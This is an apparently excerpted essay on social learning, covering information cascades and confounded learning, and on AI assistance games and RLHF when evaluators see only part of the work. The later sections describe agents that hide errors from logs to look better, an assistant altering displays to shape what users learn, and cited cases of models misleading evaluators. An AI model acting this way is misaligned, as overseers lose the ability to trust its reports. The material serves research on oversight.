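Suppose a new restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad. People arrive one at a time, and each has a private observation, such as a friend's opinion, that is right 70 percent of the time. Economists call this a *signal*. Each person sees whether earlier people went in, but not their signals or whether they enjoyed the meal. Everyone wants to go in only if the restaurant is good, and tosses a coin if good and bad seem equally likely.

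The first person has nothing else to go on and follows their signal. If they go in, everyone knows that their signal was good.

The second person also goes in if their own signal is good. If it is bad, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

Now suppose both have gone in, and the third person has a bad signal. The probability of seeing two people go in is:

- if the restaurant is good: 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595
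- if it is bad: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195

The two choices therefore favor a good restaurant by about 3.1 to 1. The third person's bad signal counts against it by only 7 to 3, which leaves odds of 1.3 to 1 that the restaurant is good. So the third person goes in despite the bad signal, and would also have gone in with a good one. This is an *information cascade*, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

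The fourth person knows that the third would have gone in with either signal, so they learn nothing from that choice. They face the same odds as the third person and also go in, as does everyone after them. A hundred diners then provide no more evidence than the first two, and treating each diner as separate evidence would repeat the mistake with the queue of stopped cars.

If the first two people choose differently, their signals must have been opposite. The signals cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

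After two choices, a correct cascade has therefore begun with probability 0.595 and a wrong one with probability 0.195. Otherwise, with probability 0.21, the process starts again with the same probabilities, so about 25 percent of groups (0.195 / 0.79) eventually get stuck on the wrong choice, compared with 30 percent of people choosing alone. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten choices is 0.21⁵, or about 4 in 10,000.

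People would do far better if they could see one another's signals instead of just their choices. The majority of eleven signals would be wrong only 8 percent of the time, and the error would shrink toward zero with more signals. Watching choices gives the group less than a fifth of that possible improvement. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, shows that this fraction stays below one half however accurate the signals are.

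The outcome depends heavily on who happens to choose first. If the first two signals are good and the next hundred are bad, everyone may still go in. A slightly better-informed first person can make the group worse off. If the first person's signal is right 71 percent of the time, a second person with an opposite signal defers instead of tossing a coin, and so does everyone else. The group then relies on one signal and is right 71 percent of the time instead of 75. According to the 2021 survey, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones.

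Cascades also break easily, because everyone knows how little evidence is behind them. Suppose a newspaper prints one bad review that is as reliable as a private signal. The odds that the restaurant is good fall from 3.1:1 to 1.3:1, and the next person with a bad signal walks past, even if a thousand people have gone in before. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch point out that even the suspicion of a change can break a cascade. If people think there is a one in four chance that a new chef has made the restaurant equally likely to be good or bad, the probability that it is good falls from 0.75 to 0.69. The next person will then follow their own signal, whether or not there is a new chef.

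In Banerjee's model, as the survey describes it, people choose a point on a line rather than one of two options. Some people have no signal. The others have one that is either exactly right or worthless, and they can't tell which. Only the exact right point has any value, so someone who copies an earlier choice copies it exactly, and the group can settle on the wrong point.

### Cascades in the laboratory

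Anderson and Holt tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters chose one of two urns at random. One held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b". Six people took turns. Each privately saw one ball, which then went back into the urn, and publicly guessed which urn had been chosen. A single ball pointed to the correct urn two-thirds of the time, and a correct guess earned $2. In 56 rounds of the main version, early guesses favored one urn strongly enough to make a cascade possible. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, or 73 percent, and some settled on the wrong urn. With only six people in a round, the experiment cannot show how long cascades last.

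The 2021 survey cites an experiment by Alevy, Haigh and List at the Chicago Board of Trade, in which professional traders also followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own signals.

But people often follow others less than they should. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments of this type in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). On average, people went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. When following others was the better choice, they earned 53 percent of the possible payoff, hardly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

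This stubbornness hurts the person who shows it but can help everyone who chooses later. In the restaurant example, the odds are only 1.3 to 1 that the third person's bad signal is wrong. Someone who needed odds of 2 to 1 to ignore their own signal would walk on, and later people could learn from that. Slight overconfidence can help too. If the second person slightly overestimates the accuracy of their own signal, and others know this, the second person follows that signal instead of tossing a coin. The first two choices then reveal both signals, and the group is eventually right 81 percent of the time instead of 75.

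In *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices*, Foroughifar (2021) found that the same people made more errors when learning from others' choices than from direct signals carrying the same information. Further treatments suggested that people were often unsure how others behave, and so had trouble working out what a choice revealed. Everyone in these experiments had the same goal, but outside the laboratory an observer may also have to guess what other people like.

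### When people with different tastes cancel out

In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) modeled people who choose one after another and have different preferences. They found that people can then stop learning from others' choices even though everyone keeps using their own signal.

As an invented example, suppose the restaurant's food is either hot or mild, with equal probability at the start. Half of the people like hot food and half like mild. Everyone knows these proportions, but nobody can tell which food a particular stranger likes. People who like hot food live farther away, so they go in only if the probability that the food is hot is at least 0.8. People who like mild food go in if mild is at least as likely as hot.

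Signals now vary in strength. Given only a signal of x, the probability that the food is hot is x. The signal has density 2x if the food is hot and 2(1 − x) if it is mild, so signals near 1 are more common when the food is hot and signals near 0 when it is mild.

Suppose earlier choices have raised the probability of hot food to 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1. Someone who likes hot food needs odds of at least 4 to 1, so they go in only with a signal of at least 2/3. Someone who likes mild food goes in only with a signal of at most 1/3, which brings the odds down to even or lower. The table shows how often people go in.

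| | Food is hot | Food is mild |
|---|---|---|
| People who like hot food | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| People who like mild food | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Everyone | 1/3 | 1/3 |

One person in three goes in, whichever kind of food the restaurant serves. Seeing someone go in or walk on therefore leaves the probability of hot food at 2/3, and watching a thousand more people would teach an observer nothing about the food. Smith and Sørensen call this *confounded learning*. Unlike in a cascade, where people ignore their signals and all do the same thing, people here use their signals and keep making different choices, but the reactions of the two groups cancel out.

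The public belief moves toward this point without anyone intending it. At the start, when the odds are even, 30.5 percent of people go in if the food is hot and 39.5 percent if it is mild, so each choice is slightly informative. As the probability of hot food approaches 2/3, the two rates converge and each choice reveals less. A belief that starts at even odds never gets past 2/3, so if the food is hot, people never find out. If it is mild, they find out half the time and otherwise get stuck at 2/3. The figure is one half because the final Bayesian belief must on average equal the starting one. Across both kinds of restaurant, three-quarters of groups end at 2/3 and one quarter at zero, which averages 0.5.

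The reactions can cancel out exactly even when the groups are unequal in size. If 55 percent of people liked hot food, the reactions would cancel out when the probability of hot food was 0.60 instead of 0.67. In this example, they cancel out at some probability whenever the share who like hot food is between 20 and 80 percent. Outside that range, the larger group's reactions always outweigh the smaller group's, and people eventually learn the truth.

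Confounding requires the groups to react to the same evidence in opposite ways. If everyone liked hot food and people differed only in how sure they needed to be before going in, more of them would go in if the food was hot than if it wasn't, whatever the public belief, so their choices would always reveal something.

It also requires that observers cannot tell who likes what. Seeing a stranger go in is uninformative at 2/3, but seeing someone known to like hot food go in would multiply the odds of hot food by five. The stranger's choice is ambiguous in the same way as a single driver's braking. Finally, people must have only their signals and a limited set of visible choices to go on, because a single diner who came out and described the food would end the confusion.

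### Small mistakes about other people's tastes

Everyone in Smith and Sørensen's model knows how tastes are distributed, but real people often get this wrong. Studies have found, for example, that people underestimate how unequal wealth is and overestimate how polarized political attitudes are. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, prove that even a small mistake of this kind can make everyone certain of something false about the world.

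In this model, a very large number of people try to learn a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the quality of a film. Each person gets one private signal at the start. In every later round, they meet a random person and see which of two actions that person takes. The actions depend on both people's beliefs and their tastes. If everyone knows the true distribution of tastes, nearly everyone eventually learns the true value.

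One mistake Frick and colleagues consider is underestimating the number of fake recommendations. In an invented example, nobody has yet seen a film whose quality is between 0 and 100. Genuine fans recommend it if they believe its quality is above their personal standard, and these standards are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Two percent of people are paid to recommend it whatever they think, but everyone believes only 1 percent are.

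Suppose the true quality is 50, and people have correctly concluded this from the trailer. The share who recommend the film is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.51, but people expected 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.505. Their best explanation for the extra recommendations is that the film is slightly better than they thought, with a quality of 50.5. Because they now believe this, slightly more of them recommend it, and the share again exceeds what they expected. If everyone could see the overall share in each round, the believed quality would reach 82 after 100 rounds and 93 after 200.

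The process stops only when people see what they expect. With x for the believed quality as a fraction of 100, this means:

0.02 + 0.98x = 0.01 + 0.99x

The only solution is x = 1, a perfect film. The true quality does not appear in the equation, so a film with a quality of 20 would end up with the same reputation. Frick and colleagues call this *decoupling*. People's own signals matter less as they see more of other people's actions, and those actions depend on the truth only through what the people taking them already believe.

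In a comparison case, an observer watches people recommend the film after seeing it, so their recommendations depend directly on its real quality. An observer who made the same mistake about fakes would conclude that the quality was 50.5 and continue to believe that.

People who underestimate how much tastes vary all become certain of the same moderate value, whatever the truth is, while those who overestimate it tend toward one extreme or the other. Under mild mathematical conditions, any mistake about this variation limits people to a finite number of possible conclusions, though not every small mistake leads to a single one. For any value in the range, an arbitrarily small mistake can make everyone certain of it.

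Several assumptions produce this result:

- People get private signals only at the start and never find out how their choices turned out. If they kept getting new signals, their beliefs would stay tied to the truth, though very weak signals would hardly help.
- They never question their view of other people's tastes. Someone who gave the true distribution even a small probability could not end up certain of the same falsehood regardless of the facts, although they might still fail to learn the truth.
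- The fact they are trying to learn can take many values. With only a few, a small enough mistake does no harm. If the film could only be a 20 or an 80, a few extra recommendations for a 20 would not make anyone think it was an 80.
- They go on learning from each other indefinitely. In the example, the error after the first round is only half a point, so people would do better to stop there.

In the main model everyone makes the same mistake about the distribution of tastes. If some people instead know the true distribution and exactly how many others are mistaken, they learn the truth, and their choices keep the others close to it. But if the better-informed people are even slightly wrong about that number, everyone can again become certain of the same falsehood.

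Bohren and Hauser reached a more reassuring result in a similar setting, where people choose one after another: small mistakes leave learning intact. Frick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Bohren and Hauser's assumption that new public information keeps arriving, or that some people always act on their own signals alone, so the facts keep influencing beliefs. Which result applies therefore depends on how much people learn directly from the world and how much only from one another. *Learning about informativeness* (2024) cites a finding by Arieli and colleagues that some mistakes even help. People who slightly underestimate how well informed others are can do better, because on average only a finite number of them choose wrongly.

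### What helps people find the truth

Cascades start partly because a yes-or-no choice reveals little. If people could choose from a continuous range, and their choice shifted with every change in belief, each choice would reveal the signal behind it. But a few more options may not be enough. The 2021 survey considers people who pick a number between 0 and 1. The truth is either 0 or 1, and the penalty is the squared distance from it. Signals are again right 70 percent of the time. With only 0 and 1 to choose from, the first person follows their signal and has an expected penalty of 0.3. If 0.5 is also available, its penalty is always 0.25, so the first person picks it whatever their signal. That choice reveals nothing, so everyone else picks 0.5 too. The group's root mean squared error is then 0.5, compared with 0.39 with only two options. With five evenly spaced options, it falls below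 0.2. When signals are right only 51 percent of the time, even 49 options are no better than three.

Occasional very strong signals also help. In the restaurant example, no signal counts for more than 7 to 3, so a cascade begins once the public odds are beyond that. An earlier version of Smith and Sørensen's paper, from 1996, shows that people with the same tastes can settle on a wrong choice only if there is such a limit. Without one, somebody eventually gets a signal strong enough to go against the crowd, and the next people take notice because the choice is so surprising. But this can take a very long time. Removing the limit also doesn't prevent confounding, which occurred in the example with hot and mild food even though the signals there had no limit.

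Strong signals help only if people bother to get them. Suppose asking a friend about the restaurant takes a little effort. The first person asks. The second doesn't, because the answer could at most cancel out the first person's choice, so copying that choice is just as good. Nobody after them asks either, and the group is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than one person alone. According to the survey, several models with much richer signals and choices lead to a similar conclusion. People learn the full truth only if some information is always available with almost no effort.

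Having some people choose without seeing what others have done can also help. In a model by Bohren that the survey describes, such people keep arriving, and their choices can break a wrong cascade. The others can't tell which people chose independently, so they need a roughly correct idea of how common such people are. People who think most others decided independently, when in fact most copied, take a long run of identical choices as overwhelming evidence and can become certain of something false. People who make the opposite mistake attribute almost every choice to copying, and their beliefs fluctuate forever.

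Seeing how earlier choices turned out can end a cascade, as when someone has a bad meal, but people see results only for options that somebody has tried. In the survey's example, one option is worth either 1 or −1 and a second is worth either 2 or −2, with equal probability. Suppose somebody tries the first and everyone sees that it is worth 1. The next person gets a favorable signal about the second option. Such signals are right 70 percent of the time, so the option's expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. That is less than the certain 1, so they choose the first option, and so does everyone after them. Nobody ever tries the second option, even though half the time it would have been worth twice as much.

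## Telling what a person saw from what the person wants when an AI assists them

Someone who picks a restaurant by watching strangers has to guess what those strangers like. An AI assistant also has to guess what the person it works for likes, but the two share a goal, and the assistant can often affect what the person sees.

Researchers model this situation as an *assistance game*. A person and an AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function, so the AI has to learn it from what the person does. The person can also choose actions that help the AI understand, which a driver who is just getting to work has no reason to do. In earlier analyses, both sides could see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, instead allow each side to have private observations.

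Suppose one of two boxes holds tea and the other coffee. Only the person can read the labels, and they take the left box. If the AI knows which drink they prefer, it can infer what the left box holds, and if it knows what the left box holds, it can infer which drink they prefer. If it knows neither, and all four combinations of preference and placement were equally likely at the start, two remain possible. Either the person prefers tea and the tea is on the left, or they prefer coffee and the coffee is on the left. The probability that the person prefers tea is still 0.5, and so is the probability that the tea is on the left.

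The AI has still learned that the person likes whatever is in the left box. It can bring them the same box tomorrow, but it doesn't know what to order for them in a café. If it had started with a probability of 0.7 that the person prefers tea, seeing the choice would raise its probability that the left box holds tea from 0.5 to 0.7, but its probability that they prefer tea would stay at 0.7.

Even when only the person's preferences are hidden, these games can be hard to solve. In the test game of *AssistanceZero* (2025), a standard reinforcement learning method produced an assistant that did not help at all. The paper's method plans ahead with a search adapted from AlphaZero, a game-playing program.

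### When hiding something helps the assistant learn

A choice reveals a preference only if the options differ in the relevant way. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a researcher picks one of two computers for a job. Each computer is built around either graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. The researcher cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. Later, the assistant will have to choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for her.

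Suppose both computers available today are CPU machines, one from each maker. Her choice will show which maker she prefers, but not whether she prefers GPUs. But the assistant can change the display so that one of them looks like a GPU machine. Her choice then shows whether she prefers GPUs, which matters later.

The first choice is worth 1 point if she gets the machine she prefers, and the later one is worth 10. If all preferences are equally likely, she gets 1 point now with an honest display, but an average of 5 later because the assistant has to guess. With the altered display, she picks between the two makers blindly and gets an average of 0.5 now, but 10 later. The average total rises from 6 to 10.5.

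Emmons and colleagues call this *observation interference*. An assistant's action interferes if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given the person a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second by degrading the first.

They avoid the word "deception" because a researcher who knows the assistant's rule can allow for it. She would be less certain about her computers, but her probabilities would still be correct on average. But a researcher who doesn't know the rule would believe something false about her computers.

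If the person plays optimally, which here means using her choice as a code, the assistant no longer gains by interfering. She could take the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. This also earns 10.5 points, but she and the assistant would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would have to ignore her preference between the makers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the general principle that what an assistant should infer from an action depends on the person's whole strategy. Taking the first machine indicates a preference for GPUs if she is using the code, but a preference for Intel if she is just choosing the maker she likes.

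A simpler remedy is to let the person say what she prefers. She can then pick her favorite machine today, and the assistant can pick correctly later, for a total of 11 points. Emmons and colleagues prove that if both sides can send messages freely, some optimal solution has no interference, even if the person always takes the option she likes best. Letting only the assistant send messages is not enough, because the person has the information that the assistant lacks.

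The proof assigns no penalty to messages, but answering questions takes time. In this example, altering the display would still be worthwhile if answering a question lowered her score by more than half a point. The calculation also leaves out any harm to her trust in the assistant if she finds out.

### When the assistant knows something the person does not

The assistant may also hide things to convey information that only it has. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its graphics chips. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the user's other software. It cannot send a message, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best strategy is to remove the incompatible ones. If four versions are available and one is compatible, this raises the user's chance of picking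 correctly from 25% to 100%.

Here the user, rather than the assistant, learns about a hidden state from the other's action. The shorter list is more informative than the full one if the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, but less informative if the assistant might have removed versions at random. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole strategies, which accounts for what the person can infer from the assistant's rule. They prove that there is always an optimal solution that avoids this kind of interference.

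The assistant has a third reason to interfere when the person is noisily rational. For example, a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only identifies the better setting. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4.

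| What the user reads | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full page, better setting worth 7 | 0.999 | 6.994 |
| Full page, better setting worth 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Full page, both cases together | 0.865 | 3.862 |
| Summary | 0.982 | 3.928 |

The summary does slightly better because, in the noisily rational model, people make more mistakes when less is at stake, and the summary hides from the user that only 1 point is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a long page is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include page length.

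The result also depends on how accurate the user is. The model multiplies rewards by a number β before converting them to probabilities, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The table uses β = 1. With β = 0.1, the full page earns 2.60 and the summary 2.39. This argument for hiding information therefore applies to people who are already fairly accurate, and only if their mistakes follow the formula. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with human subjects to future work.

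### Five products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products to study the trade-off between passing on information and destroying it. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those it expects to be worst, and the person then picks from the rest using only the first numbers.

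The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting and varied the person's accuracy (β) from 0.01 to 100. The rules are simple enough that one can calculate the average payoff exactly at the two extremes. The assistant sees two of its numbers in the first two columns and all five in the last.

| Products hidden | Person picks at random | Person always picks the best visible number | Same person, assistant sees all five |
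|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

The simulations showed the same pattern. If the person picks almost at random, the assistant should hide all but one product, which amounts to choosing for them. If the person picks well, hiding too much keeps them from using what they know, and with two private numbers the assistant should hide only one product. The assistant should hide more when it has more private information, and nothing when it has none.

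Hiding products is still a poor substitute for sharing the numbers directly. If the assistant could tell the person all five of its numbers, and the person then picked the product with the highest total, the average payoff would be 1.48.

### When evaluators see only part of the work

An assistant that plays an assistance game well will sometimes reveal its own failures. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant tries to install CUDA and succeeds half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which earns 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment and earns nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the user and assistant earn half a point on average.

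Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems, can have the opposite effect. Human evaluators compare pieces of an AI's behavior, a program learns a reward function that explains their choices, and training adjusts the AI to get more of that reward. The standard method assumes the evaluators saw everything the AI did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they did not.

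They model the evaluator as noisily rational:

P(prefers first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

V₁ and V₂ are the values the evaluator expects the two pieces of behavior to have, given what the evaluator could see. A program that assumes the evaluator saw everything treats these as the true values, and so learns to reward what looks good. It mistakes an effect of the evaluator's limited view for a preference. The mistake is similar to the one in the parked-van example, except that there the learners saw less than the driver they were watching, whereas here the evaluator sees less than the system in training.

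Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, comparing the trained system with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: evaluators overestimate the system more than they would the best one, and it looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: evaluators underestimate the system less than they would the best one, but its true value is lower. It pays too much to make a good impression, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

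They prove that at least one of the two must occur if what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened, the system that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best system does not look best.

In the paper's main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can now stop or try to install CUDA. Success brings the total to 11, and a failure that appears in the log brings it to −4. The agent can also add an instruction that keeps errors out of the log, in which case a failure brings the total to −5, because the evaluator would dislike the concealment.

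An evaluator who sees nothing about CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. If they consider these equally likely, they estimate the log's value as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The next table shows the average values when the installation succeeds half the time, and when it succeeds one time in ten and a more suspicious evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.9.

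| Agent's behavior | True value, likely success | Apparent value, likely success | True value, unlikely success | Apparent value, unlikely success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the agent should try the installation and log any errors, but training favors deceptive inflation, in which the agent hides the errors because that looks better. An evaluator who gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/6 would prevent this, but suspicion causes a different problem. In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a cover-up. Training therefore favors overjustification, in which the agent tries an installation that will probably fail because the log at least proves that it is hiding nothing.

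Evaluators who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaves would not make these mistakes. If they knew that the agent always hides errors, they would interpret every silent log as a failure and assign hiding errors its true value of 3.

Experiments have found systems that benefit from an evaluator's limited view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes several. In one from 2017, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 study, a language model convinced its simulated evaluator that it had finished a checklist by editing a file without the evaluator's knowledge. In another 2024 study, language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side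 Partially Observable Games* (2026), once one deceptive output got past the monitoring during training, such outputs quickly came to dominate the agent's behavior.

### What modeling the evaluator's view can repair

The training program could instead take into account what evaluators saw and what they probably believed about the rest. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators and gave the program the evaluators' exact beliefs. They used the two CUDA cases and two similar ones in which an agent installs NumPy, a Python package. The standard method learned the wrong behavior in all four cases, while the method that accounted for what evaluators saw and believed learned the best behavior in three.

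It failed in the first CUDA case, where it still learned to hide errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the feedback shows only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are really worth 11, but if the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 21 with error-hiding and 1 without would produce the same feedback. Hiding errors would then be worth 8 on average and logging them −1.5.

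Lang and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the set of all changes to the values that leave the evaluator's expectations the same for everything they might see. More feedback of the same kind cannot remove it, just as watching a thousand more approaches to the crosswalk could not show whether the driver is cautious or the street is busy. Recording the exact commands in the log would remove the ambiguity, because the evaluator could then tell the two kinds of success apart.

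The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its correct result to luck. In the two NumPy cases, the feedback determines the values except for a constant that doesn't affect behavior. The researchers prove that in such cases a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. When ambiguity remains, some values that fit the feedback can lead to worse behavior than ignoring the problem.

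### Flaws the evaluator misses

Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré therefore assume that the evaluator judges a limited number of features. They model the rating as a sum over these features, with each feature's value multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present.

In their example, an evaluator rates pieces of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Piece A is valid but contains a security flaw that the evaluator misses. Suppose a security flaw is worth −4 to the evaluator and validity is worth 3 (the values are invented). The evaluator rates A at 3. The other pieces contain no security flaws, and their ratings are enough to work out the values of the other features.

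If a program models the evaluator as having seen the flaw in A, it infers that flaws are worth 0, since A got the full 3 points for validity. Modeling the evaluator as having missed the flaw is more accurate, but it leaves the value of flaws undetermined, because the evaluator never knowingly rated one. This is not necessarily safer, since the program could still assign flaws a positive value and reward them.

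Piece B has the same features as A, including a flaw, but this time the evaluator notices the flaw and rates the piece 3 − 4 = −1. The program that models the evaluator's beliefs can subtract the value of validity, 3, from B's rating and correctly infer that a flaw is worth −4, even though the evaluator missed the one in A. The program that assumes the evaluator saw everything has two different ratings for code that looks identical to it. Its best fit is their average, 1, so it puts the value of a flaw at 1 − 3 = −2.

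Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines all the values if every combination of features that can really occur can be built by adding and subtracting combinations that evaluators believe they have seen. So the evaluator can miss some flaws, as long as they notice others and the program knows which ones they miss. But a program that knows the evaluator has missed a flaw could also point it out, which might be simpler than correcting the rating.

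The program can use a more flexible model of the evaluator instead of an exact one, as long as that model can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and the feedback still leaves no ambiguity. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may already contain the concepts people use. They do not test this proposal experimentally.

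Lang and colleagues also suggest letting evaluators ask the AI about what they could not see. This helps only if the answers are true, and developers do not usually train models to report their own misbehavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a way to train a model in a separate observer role, in which it answers questions about what it did as an assistant. Training rewards answers that accurately describe the assistant's behavior.

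The observer scored an average of 0.907 on five tests that were not part of its training, compared with 0.828 for monitoring transcripts from outside. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the behavior ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The observer puts about one such pair in eleven in the wrong order. The tests measure only how well it detects misbehavior, not what an AI would learn from evaluators who relied on its answers.
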